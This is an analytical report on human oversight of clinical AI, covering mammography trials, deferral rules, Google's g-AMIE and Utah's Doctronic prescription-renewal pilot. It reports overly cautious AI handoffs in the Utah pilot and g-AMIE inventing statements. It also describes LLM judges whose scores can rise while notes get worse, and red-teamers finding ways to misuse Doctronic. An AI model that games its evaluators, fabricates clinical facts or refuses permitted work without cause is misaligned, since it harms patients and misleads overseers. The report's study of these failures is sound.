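The objection that doctors lacked experience with AI was fair in 2023, when Goh and colleagues ran their first trial and many participants had hardly used a chatbot, but it is weaker now. In Wu and colleagues' study, 47 of the 101 physicians said they used AI often or daily, yet the group still scored below the best models. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training. A better-designed collaboration may help more than experience does. Everett and colleagues used the same six cases as Goh and colleagues, and also a version of GPT-4, but their doctors came within 2 to 5 points of the AI's own score.

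The objection to written cases is much stronger. In most of these tests, somebody had already talked to the patient, examined them, chosen which findings mattered and written them down. The AI's scores of 92% and 77% depend on that work, but doctors get no credit for it in the comparison. The Nigerian trial gives some idea of how much the work matters. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms noted by the physician instead of those noted by the health worker, its advice improved, but it still closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'. The physicians' own plans were the standard, so the comparison was bound to favor them, but the improvement does show that the model's advice depends on who examines the patient.

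This supports having a doctor see the patient more than it supports having one approve the AI's conclusion afterwards. Tests on written cases can't rule out that review protects patients, but that isn't evidence that it does. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients for whom the AI's decision was final with patients whose doctor could overrule it. The Kenyan and Nigerian trials compared people who had AI advice with people who did not, so they can't show whether clinicians' changes to that advice did more good than harm.

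## How is the doctor's part built into clinical work?

Whether a doctor catches an AI system's mistakes depends partly on how the hospital organises her work: what she sees, when she sees it, how much time she has and what she can do if she disagrees. A hospital can change all of these without changing the model or hiring different doctors.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if four conditions hold. Each of these conditions could plausibly fail in a hospital.

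1. **Causal power.** The reviewer can change the system's output or its effects. A junior radiologist lacks this power if she may comment on the AI's report but only a consultant can stop it from going out.
2. **Epistemic access.** She knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. A doctor who gets a sepsis alarm without the readings behind it does not, and neither does one who has never heard that the developer tested the model only on adults.
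3. **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and then do it, which includes keeping her attention on the task. A doctor with 60 drafts to sign in the last half hour of a shift has 30 seconds for each.
4. **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. If the hospital pays her for each report she signs, she may mainly want to finish the queue.

Review can fail even when the reviewer has enough time, because the work is monotonous. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 400 mammograms a week will see two or three cancers.

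Epistemic access is the hardest condition to meet. The Nigerian health workers were free to ignore the language model's feedback and had the patients in front of them, but they could hardly tell its good advice from its bad, so by this definition they didn't know enough to oversee it.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A doctor who lacks one of them is therefore both a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

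### Reading the same image

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist opens a mammogram, sees the areas that the AI has marked, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. AI-STREAM tested this in South Korea's screening programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Showing the marks raised the number of cancers found from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women without a significant change in recalls, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But the radiologist never forms an opinion without the software's help, so a wrong mark can mislead her from the start.

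Using the AI as a second reader avoids this:

1. A radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing the AI's result and records her finding.
2. The software reads the same mammogram.
3. If either of them flags it, a panel of radiologists discusses it and decides whether to recall the woman.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this arrangement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and that a high enough AI score sent the mammogram to the panel even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the researchers compare combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04), though people still made the final decision about recall.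 A second reader adds nothing when both readers miss the same cancer, and each additional flag takes up the panel's time.

An AI can also sort cases by urgency. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the probability of a bleed in each new head scan. The hospital can use that estimate to move the scan up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the AI affects only how long each patient waits.

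Suppose 20 scans are waiting and each takes 10 minutes to read. A patient whose scan is last will wait 190 minutes for a radiologist to open it, or hardly any time if the software moves it to the top. But if the software misses a bleed in the tenth scan and moves five later scans ahead of it because of false alarms, the tenth patient's wait goes up from 90 minutes to 140. The radiologist may also look less carefully at scans near the bottom of the list because she knows the software didn't flag them.

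### When should an AI pass a case to a doctor?

Under deferral, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a doctor. The hospital needs a rule for choosing which cases to pass on, and the simplest one compares the expected loss from each option.

Say the AI is right about a case with probability *p*, and the doctor with probability *q*. An error costs *L*, and the doctor's time costs *c* in the same units. The expected costs are:

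- if the AI decides: (1 − *p*) × *L*
- if the doctor decides: (1 − *q*) × *L* + *c*

The AI should defer when the second cost is lower than the first, which simplifies to

*q* − *p* > *c*/*L*

The AI should defer when the doctor's accuracy, *q*, exceeds its own, *p*, by more than *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of her time and *L* is the loss from an error. With *L* = 100, *c* = 2 and *q* = 0.92, the required gap is 2/100 = 0.02, so the AI should defer when *p* is below 0.90.

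| Probability that the AI is right | Expected cost if the AI decides | Expected cost if the doctor decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 | 10 | Doctor |
| 0.91 | 9 | 10 | AI |
| 0.97 | 3 | 10 | AI |

In the middle row, the doctor is slightly more accurate than the AI, but preventing the errors she would catch is worth less than her time.

The rule works only if *p* is calibrated. If the AI gives a probability of 0.95 to cases it gets right only 85% of the time, it will keep all of them and make 150 errors in every 1,000, where the doctor would have made 80. A hospital therefore has to keep checking calibration on its own patients.

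The doctor's accuracy, *q*, is just as easy to get wrong. A hospital will probably measure it on ordinary cases, but the doctor now receives only the ones that are difficult for the AI. Suppose she is right about 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and four cases in five are easy. Her average is 0.92, as in the example, but for hard cases the AI should defer only when *p* is below 0.78. If it keeps using 0.90, it will pass her hard cases in which it has an 85% chance of being right. Deferring these cases lowers the accuracy on them from 85% to 80% and raises the expected cost of each from 15 to 22. Deskilling may also lower her accuracy over time.

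The rule also gives every error the same cost, whereas a hospital would have to weigh missed cancers and needless recalls separately.

Even a well-calibrated AI will be confident in some wrong answers, and it will not pass those cases to a doctor. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that grade other systems' output, and recommends that clinicians review a random sample of unflagged cases. The same check suits deferral. If doctors recheck 300 randomly chosen cases that the AI kept and find no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the AI keeps 10,000 cases a year, that still allows up to 100 errors.

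Sterz and colleagues describe a variant of deferral that uses conformal prediction. The model outputs a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one in at least, say, 95% of cases. The AI decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, people chose more accurately when they had to pick from the set than when they could give any answer. The weakness for medicine is that the 95% is an average over all patients, so the set could leave out the right answer much more often for people with a rare disease.

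### Breast screening in Sweden

The best-tested arrangement is the one in the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but, as Lund University notes, breast radiologists are in short supply. In the AI group, screening worked like this:

1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score.
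2. One radiologist read the mammogram if the score was low or intermediate, and two read it if the score was high.
3. The radiologists could see the software's marks on suspicious areas while reading.
4. The radiologists, not the software, decided whom to recall.

In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The figures in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one.

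| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than without AI. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it met that limit, but AI did not clearly reduce interval cancers.

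The benefit to the women is harder to judge. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment or saved their lives, while others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of these in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. The published results don't cover deaths from breast cancer.

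The software in the trial both chose how many radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much each function contributed. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the results support using one reader instead of two for most women, but not removing radiologists entirely.

Larger programmes have had similar results outside a trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, at about the same recall rate. PRAIM did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

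Few medical AI systems have evidence nearly as good as MASAI's. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

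### The AI takes the history and the doctor approves the plan

A hospital can also divide the work on each patient between the AI and clinicians. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out five levels for doing so, which apply to a particular action in a particular workflow, not to a whole product. At the two lowest levels, A0 and A1, the AI gives information or advice. At A2 it prepares an action, such as an order for a blood test, and a person must authorise it for that patient. At A3 it acts within set limits without that authorisation, and at A4 it manages care and adapts as it goes. Review of decisions therefore ends between A2 and A3. Liu and Liu want authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, which would rule out a doctor approving 50 orders with one click.

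Google tested an arrangement at about this level with its chatbot AMIE. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version called g-AMIE that interviews patients but may not tell them a diagnosis or a plan. It works as follows:

1. The patient describes the problem in a text chat, and g-AMIE asks about symptoms, medicines and medical history.
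2. Once it has a list of likely diagnoses, it asks further questions to narrow them down. A second AI program checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain personal medical advice.
3. g-AMIE summarises the conversation, asks the patient to confirm the summary and says that a doctor will review the case.
4. It writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
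5. Later, a primary care doctor opens a screen with the full conversation, the note and the draft side by side. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The patient hears no diagnosis until step 5. Other companies involve the doctor earlier. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. This catches bad replies sooner, but Vedadi and colleagues point out that the number of doctors available at that moment limits how many conversations the service can handle.

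In a test, g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 less experienced primary care doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same restrictions. The supervising doctors were not told who or what had done each interview.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
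| Important warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The study's comparison between AI and clinicians is unfair to the clinicians. Doctors normally discuss a diagnosis with the patient as they go, and those in the study had no training in working by text or in withholding advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

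The supervising doctors judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups, needed a clinically important edit. But when independent doctors compared g-AMIE's notes before and after editing, they found no significant improvement in quality. The edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7% of the scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. The supervisors did reliably correct statements that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added tests or more urgent care. The supervisors and the independent doctors may have disagreed partly because the setting gave them different ideas of what the note was for.

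A supervisor's review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but it was tiring, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. In interviews, the supervisors also said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. They could read the conversation and withhold the message, but they couldn't ask the patient another question without ordering a new consultation. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the design restricted what the supervisors could know.

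### Making reviewers less likely to accept errors

Hospitals have several possible remedies for automation bias, but the evidence that they work is thin.

A doctor can record her own view before she sees the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who did this scored no higher than those who saw the AI's opinion first. However, the AI was usually right in that trial, and recording a view first is meant to help when the AI is wrong. Hospitals can also use these records to see how often the AI changes doctors' minds, and in which direction. The AI should also answer before it sees the doctor's view, or it may simply repeat that view.

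Sterz and colleagues report that showing an AI's confidence score, instead of only a yes or no, has had inconsistent benefits. One reason may be that people misread the scores, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study seem to have done with intermediate probabilities.

Training has also had inconsistent benefits. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had been trained. They might have done worse without the training, but a hospital shouldn't treat training as its main safeguard.

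A hospital can also plant test cases. Airports do this with baggage X-rays, where software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon to see whether the screener notices. A hospital could add old scans to a radiologist's list, each with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI result, and tell her afterwards which ones they were. This would directly measure how often she catches errors, though only roughly. If she catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could be about 70% to 90%. Knowing that some cases are planted would presumably also keep her alert, since she would have a reason to expect errors. But planted cases take up reading time, and the hospital must keep the false results out of patients' records.

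Arranging the work to limit opportunities for the bias may be more dependable. A radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's result cannot defer to it, which makes ScreenTrustCAD's design attractive even though it needs a panel to settle disagreements.

### After the launch

A hospital also has to check whether the whole arrangement keeps working. Gaube and colleagues divide this work into three layers. In their examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. A system designer looks at results across many patients, notices that the model is getting worse and retrains it. A compliance officer uses patient reports to check that the hospital is meeting its legal obligations, and can order retraining. This division makes sense if doctors reviewing individual cases often fail to notice that a model is getting worse, as Schlicker and colleagues' experiment suggests.

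Hospitals may not be assigning these jobs. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to go on overseeing the system after launch. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because the review is small and researchers may not have described oversight that did exist. Still, the finding fits the concern in *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI often isn't clearly allocated. Agyei calls this an "accountability vacuum" and examines cases including a widely used sepsis model and diabetic eye screening in Thailand.

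A hospital that appoints someone to monitor a model also has to decide what should make that person act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers now need to find out which measurements should trigger action, and how to check a model when confirmed diagnoses are late or scarce, rather than keep arguing that monitoring is desirable.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for introducing an AI system in a hospital, which nobody has yet tested in practice. The hospital would first record the system's recommendations without showing them to anyone, and compare them with what clinicians did. It would then run a study in which clinicians see the recommendations but make the final decision. After launch, the hospital would restrict, suspend or revalidate the system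 if events chosen in advance occurred, such as a drop in accuracy or repeated overrides by clinicians.

Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. An increase may mean that the model has deteriorated, or only that a sceptical new consultant has joined the department. A low rate may mean that the model is good, or that doctors have stopped checking it. Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 4% to 8% while tired reviewers go from catching half of its errors to catching a quarter. The override rate stays at 2%, but the rate of errors that reach patients triples from 2% to 6%. A hospital that also rechecks a random sample of accepted outputs would detect this increase.

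Language models make monitoring harder because a hospital may use the same model for dozens of tasks. Some researchers propose capability-based monitoring, in which the hospital tracks abilities that many tasks share, such as summarising or translating, instead of checking each task separately. If the model starts leaving medicines out of discharge letters, staff would know to check its referral letters as well. However, a good average could hide a fault that affects only one clinic.

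AI systems can also produce far more text than clinicians could review. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one company whose system drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Developers therefore use other AI models to grade each note against criteria that clinicians have written.

These judges can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose 5 of 100 notes leave out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A judge that passes all five, and wrongly flags five good notes, matches clinicians' ratings on 90 of the 100 notes but detects none of the dangerous ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In another evaluation, of a system that advises on children's care, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe.

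Using the judge's scores to improve the system can make this worse. If developers keep whichever version scores highest, they may favour one whose errors the judge overlooks, and the scores will rise while the notes stay the same or get worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want people who had no part in building the judge to compare each new version with the old one, on cases the developers have never used and without seeing the judge's scores. After release, clinicians would still read a random sample of the notes the judge had passed. This takes much less time than reading every note, but somebody still has to set aside time for it.

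## Where does AI already decide without a doctor, and with what results?

Several AI systems already make decisions that take effect before any doctor sees them. In American clinics, software decides whether people with diabetes need to see an eye specialist. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot meant to end with a chatbot renewing prescriptions by itself.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

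Supporters of autonomous systems begin their case with the shortage of doctors. Doctronic, the company behind the Utah chatbot, told the state that all but five of Utah's counties had too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and that some counties had none. Its proposal is part of Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties had signed in October 2025.

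Waiting for a doctor can also interrupt treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) estimates that renewals make up about 80% of medication activity. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. He attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. An AI could remove only some of those obstacles, since Pavelle's examples include people who can't afford the drug.

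Supporters add that doctors cannot review everything carefully, and often don't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinicians working through queues of refill requests with little attention to each patient's recent test results. If that is normal practice, it is unfair to compare the AI with a doctor who studies every chart. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, hopes that handing over routine tasks will let each doctor manage thousands more patients, which would be impossible if the doctor still had to approve each task, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Supporters can also point to the trials in which AI alone scored higher than doctors using it.

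A rule that a doctor must approve every decision may leave people who have no doctor without any care. Suppose 1,000 people need a blood pressure prescription renewed, but only 800 can reach a doctor in time. If doctors wrongly renew 0.5% of the prescriptions they handle, 4 people get a drug they should have stopped, and the 200 who can't reach a doctor run out. If an AI that everyone can reach wrongly renews 1%, 10 people get a drug they should have stopped, but nobody runs out.

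This argument is much weaker for people who can easily see a doctor, because the AI then replaces care instead of adding to it. It also doesn't fully fit Utah, where Doctronic may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. That can help people who have lost touch with their doctor, but not people who never had one.

### Eyes, lungs and skin

The best-established autonomous system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells as LumineticsCore. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in 12 months.

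In the main trial (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018), the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% among 819 people with diabetes. It therefore missed about 13 in every 100 patients whose disease had gone beyond the mild stage. But many people with diabetes never get an eye examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people at a diabetes clinic to either an AI examination on the spot or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of the referral group. If both results held in the same clinic, the software would find about four times as many cases as referral would, even if the eye doctors missed none among the patients they saw.

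Finding a problem does not ensure treatment, though. Nine of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result did not see an eye specialist afterward. The software also looks for only one disease, so a clear result does not rule out others, such as glaucoma.

The case for using software because doctors are scarce is clearest in tuberculosis screening, since many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. In 2021 the World Health Organization conditionally recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over, but it rated the evidence as low certainty. The software gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a threshold have a sputum test to confirm or rule out the disease.

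Qin and colleagues (2021) compared five such programs with three radiologists on X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, and all five did better than the radiologists. With the threshold set for 90% sensitivity, the two best had specificities of about 73% and 74%. If 150 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis, a program like that sends about 360 people for a sputum test, including 135 of the 150 with the disease, and the other 15 go home untested. The programs did worse in older people and those who had had tuberculosis before, so each screening service has to choose a threshold that suits its population.

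ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification in 2022. It writes the report itself when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, but it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have saved radiologists about 8% of their reports. It also wrongly cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, one of which showed a critical finding. These were about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared. The share was this high partly because 72% of the patients had something abnormal.

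Hospitals in England use DERM, AI software from Skin Analytics, for patients whose family doctor suspects skin cancer. Staff photograph the mole through a magnifying lens, and at some hospitals the software can clear a mole as harmless without a dermatologist looking at it. In 2025 NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, supported using DERM for three years while researchers gather more evidence. It noted that there was little data on people with black or brown skin.

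The company reports that more than 99% of the lesions DERM clears are not melanoma. But melanoma is uncommon even among these patients, so hospitals should instead ask for the software's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it catches.

### How the Utah pilot works

These image readers answer one fixed question from a photograph or a scan. Doctronic's chatbot holds a conversation, and its decision depends on what the patient types. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a renewal works like this:

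1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
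4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise, it passes the request to a physician.

The original list had 192 drugs, including vitamins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It left out injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids. The AI is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time.

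The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only the first phase involves review of decisions as the term is used here. In the other two, the AI works autonomously and physicians monitor it.

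Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by both founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study didn't test prescription renewals, where the AI has to notice when a drug no longer suits a patient. The much higher match rate for treatment plans also suggests that the definition of a matching plan was generous.

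### The first five months

Utah published a data sheet on the pilot's first phase in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

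Of every 100 requests, a first physician approved the AI's recommendation in about 66, a second physician approved it in 4 more, and neither approved it in 2. The AI handed off the other 28, and physicians considered about 9 of these handoffs overly cautious. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

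These results are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot missed a patient's hospital stay, the reviewer probably did too. The 97% figure also counts cases where the two physicians disagreed as successes for the AI. The second physician apparently saw only the cases the first had questioned, so nobody rechecked the other 91%.

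The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated every disagreement between the AI and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. But a physician had approved every prescription in that period, so these results reflect the safety of the AI and physicians together. Even if the AI alone handled 250 patients without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%.

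The third phase might not reveal rare errors quickly. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one dangerous mistake, a 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it, and the review would come after the patient had the drug.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more requests, because physicians found many of its referrals too cautious. This would save patients time, but the 91% agreement rate would then describe an older, stricter version. The added approvals would be the cases where the AI's confidence had been lowest.

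There is even less evidence that the pilot helps patients. The state had heard that people liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages, but it had planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases. It therefore can't yet say whether the pilot has met its main goal of reducing the number of people who run out of their medicines.

### The licensing board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without this review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

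The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI has to ask about the things the board listed, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The physician's approval was a fair reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it didn't address the board's worry about the later phases, when physicians would no longer approve renewals in advance.

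Critics also objected that Doctronic did not have to see a patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full record may also contain test results, diagnoses and a note that a doctor meant to stop the drug. In May the office's *Policy Memorandum* considered three options:

- **A:** require Doctronic to obtain the record, or the patient to accept a free video appointment.
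- **B:** recommend one or the other, and record the reasons of patients who decline.
- **C:** change nothing.

The office chose B. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth companies already refill prescriptions with little information. It also argued that a strict rule might exclude the people who most need the service, since 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a patient without a record could still have had the free appointment under option A. The rule would mainly have excluded people who refused one.

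In the memorandum, the office also claims that records matter less because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before they renew three drugs that prevent blood clots, and it asks for a blood test with chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also concedes that a patient's history is most informative in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews. The choice of drugs has therefore not removed the need for records, though the office may still be right that the benefits outweigh the risk.

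In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, says the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because many patients struggle to get renewals. But she found little evidence of how well the AI performed, no plan for an independent evaluation, and terms of service in which Doctronic disclaimed liability for harm. In Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. The agreement preserves some of those visits by limiting how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

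The state has since acted on several of these criticisms. It published the five-month results, began an independent evaluation, set up a working group with the licensing board and told Doctronic to remove its malpractice disclaimer.

### From refills to diagnosis

By October 2026, Utah had also tightened its agreement with Doctronic, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the drug list. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, whereas 250 in total were enough before. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will review 2,250 prescriptions before they are issued. The state must still approve each group's move. The pilot's first term ended in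 October 2026, and the state can extend it up to twice, by a year each time.

Utah has authorised more companies. On 5 October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported new pilots in prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Days later, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that two of the state's main health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had agreed to take part. Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, up to 500,000 people in the state lack adequate mental health care.

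The acne pilot goes further than renewals, because the AI makes the diagnosis and starts the treatment. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients and prescribe* (2026) reports that patients scan their face with an app from Nolla Health and fill in a medical history. The AI scores the severity of their acne and chooses from eight approved treatments. Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy and the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. A mistake should usually do less harm than one in Doctronic's renewals, because all eight treatments go on the skin. The company's chief executive says their side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. A mistaken refill of a blood thinner could cause a serious bleed.

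### Do general language models meet the same conditions?

The image-reading programs have four things in common. Each does a narrow task, and researchers have measured how often it errs. Patients the software flags go on to a doctor or a confirming test. Someone also takes responsibility for the result. Digital Diagnostics, for example, accepts liability for its software's errors and carries malpractice insurance.

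A general chatbot such as ChatGPT meets none of these conditions by itself. People can ask it about any illness, so no single error rate describes it, and even the rate for one kind of question may change with a new version. It can tell a user to see a doctor but cannot make sure one is available. It may also fail to flag questions it cannot handle. In Afrasyab's small test on incomplete messages, doctors judged nearly half of the models' replies too confident.

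A service built around a language model can come closer, and Doctronic's is a serious attempt. Its AI can renew only 192 listed drugs and cannot change doses, which narrows the task, though the list still covers a large part of primary care. Patients can reach a physician, and the AI did not decide 28% of cases itself. The error rate is the weakest part, because it is based on agreement with the company's physicians, which is only a rough measure of whether a renewal was safe. Patients' answers also vary far more than photographs of a retina, and some patients will lie to get a drug. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse Doctronic found potential vulnerabilities, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that ordinary users are unlikely to be harmed and that hard limits block controlled substances.

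Responsibility is also less clear than the state suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires insurance and puts a licensed physician's name on every prescription. It says the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of renewals the AI handled. In the third phase, that physician may never have seen the patient's request.

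## Who requires a doctor's involvement, and who is liable when the AI is wrong?

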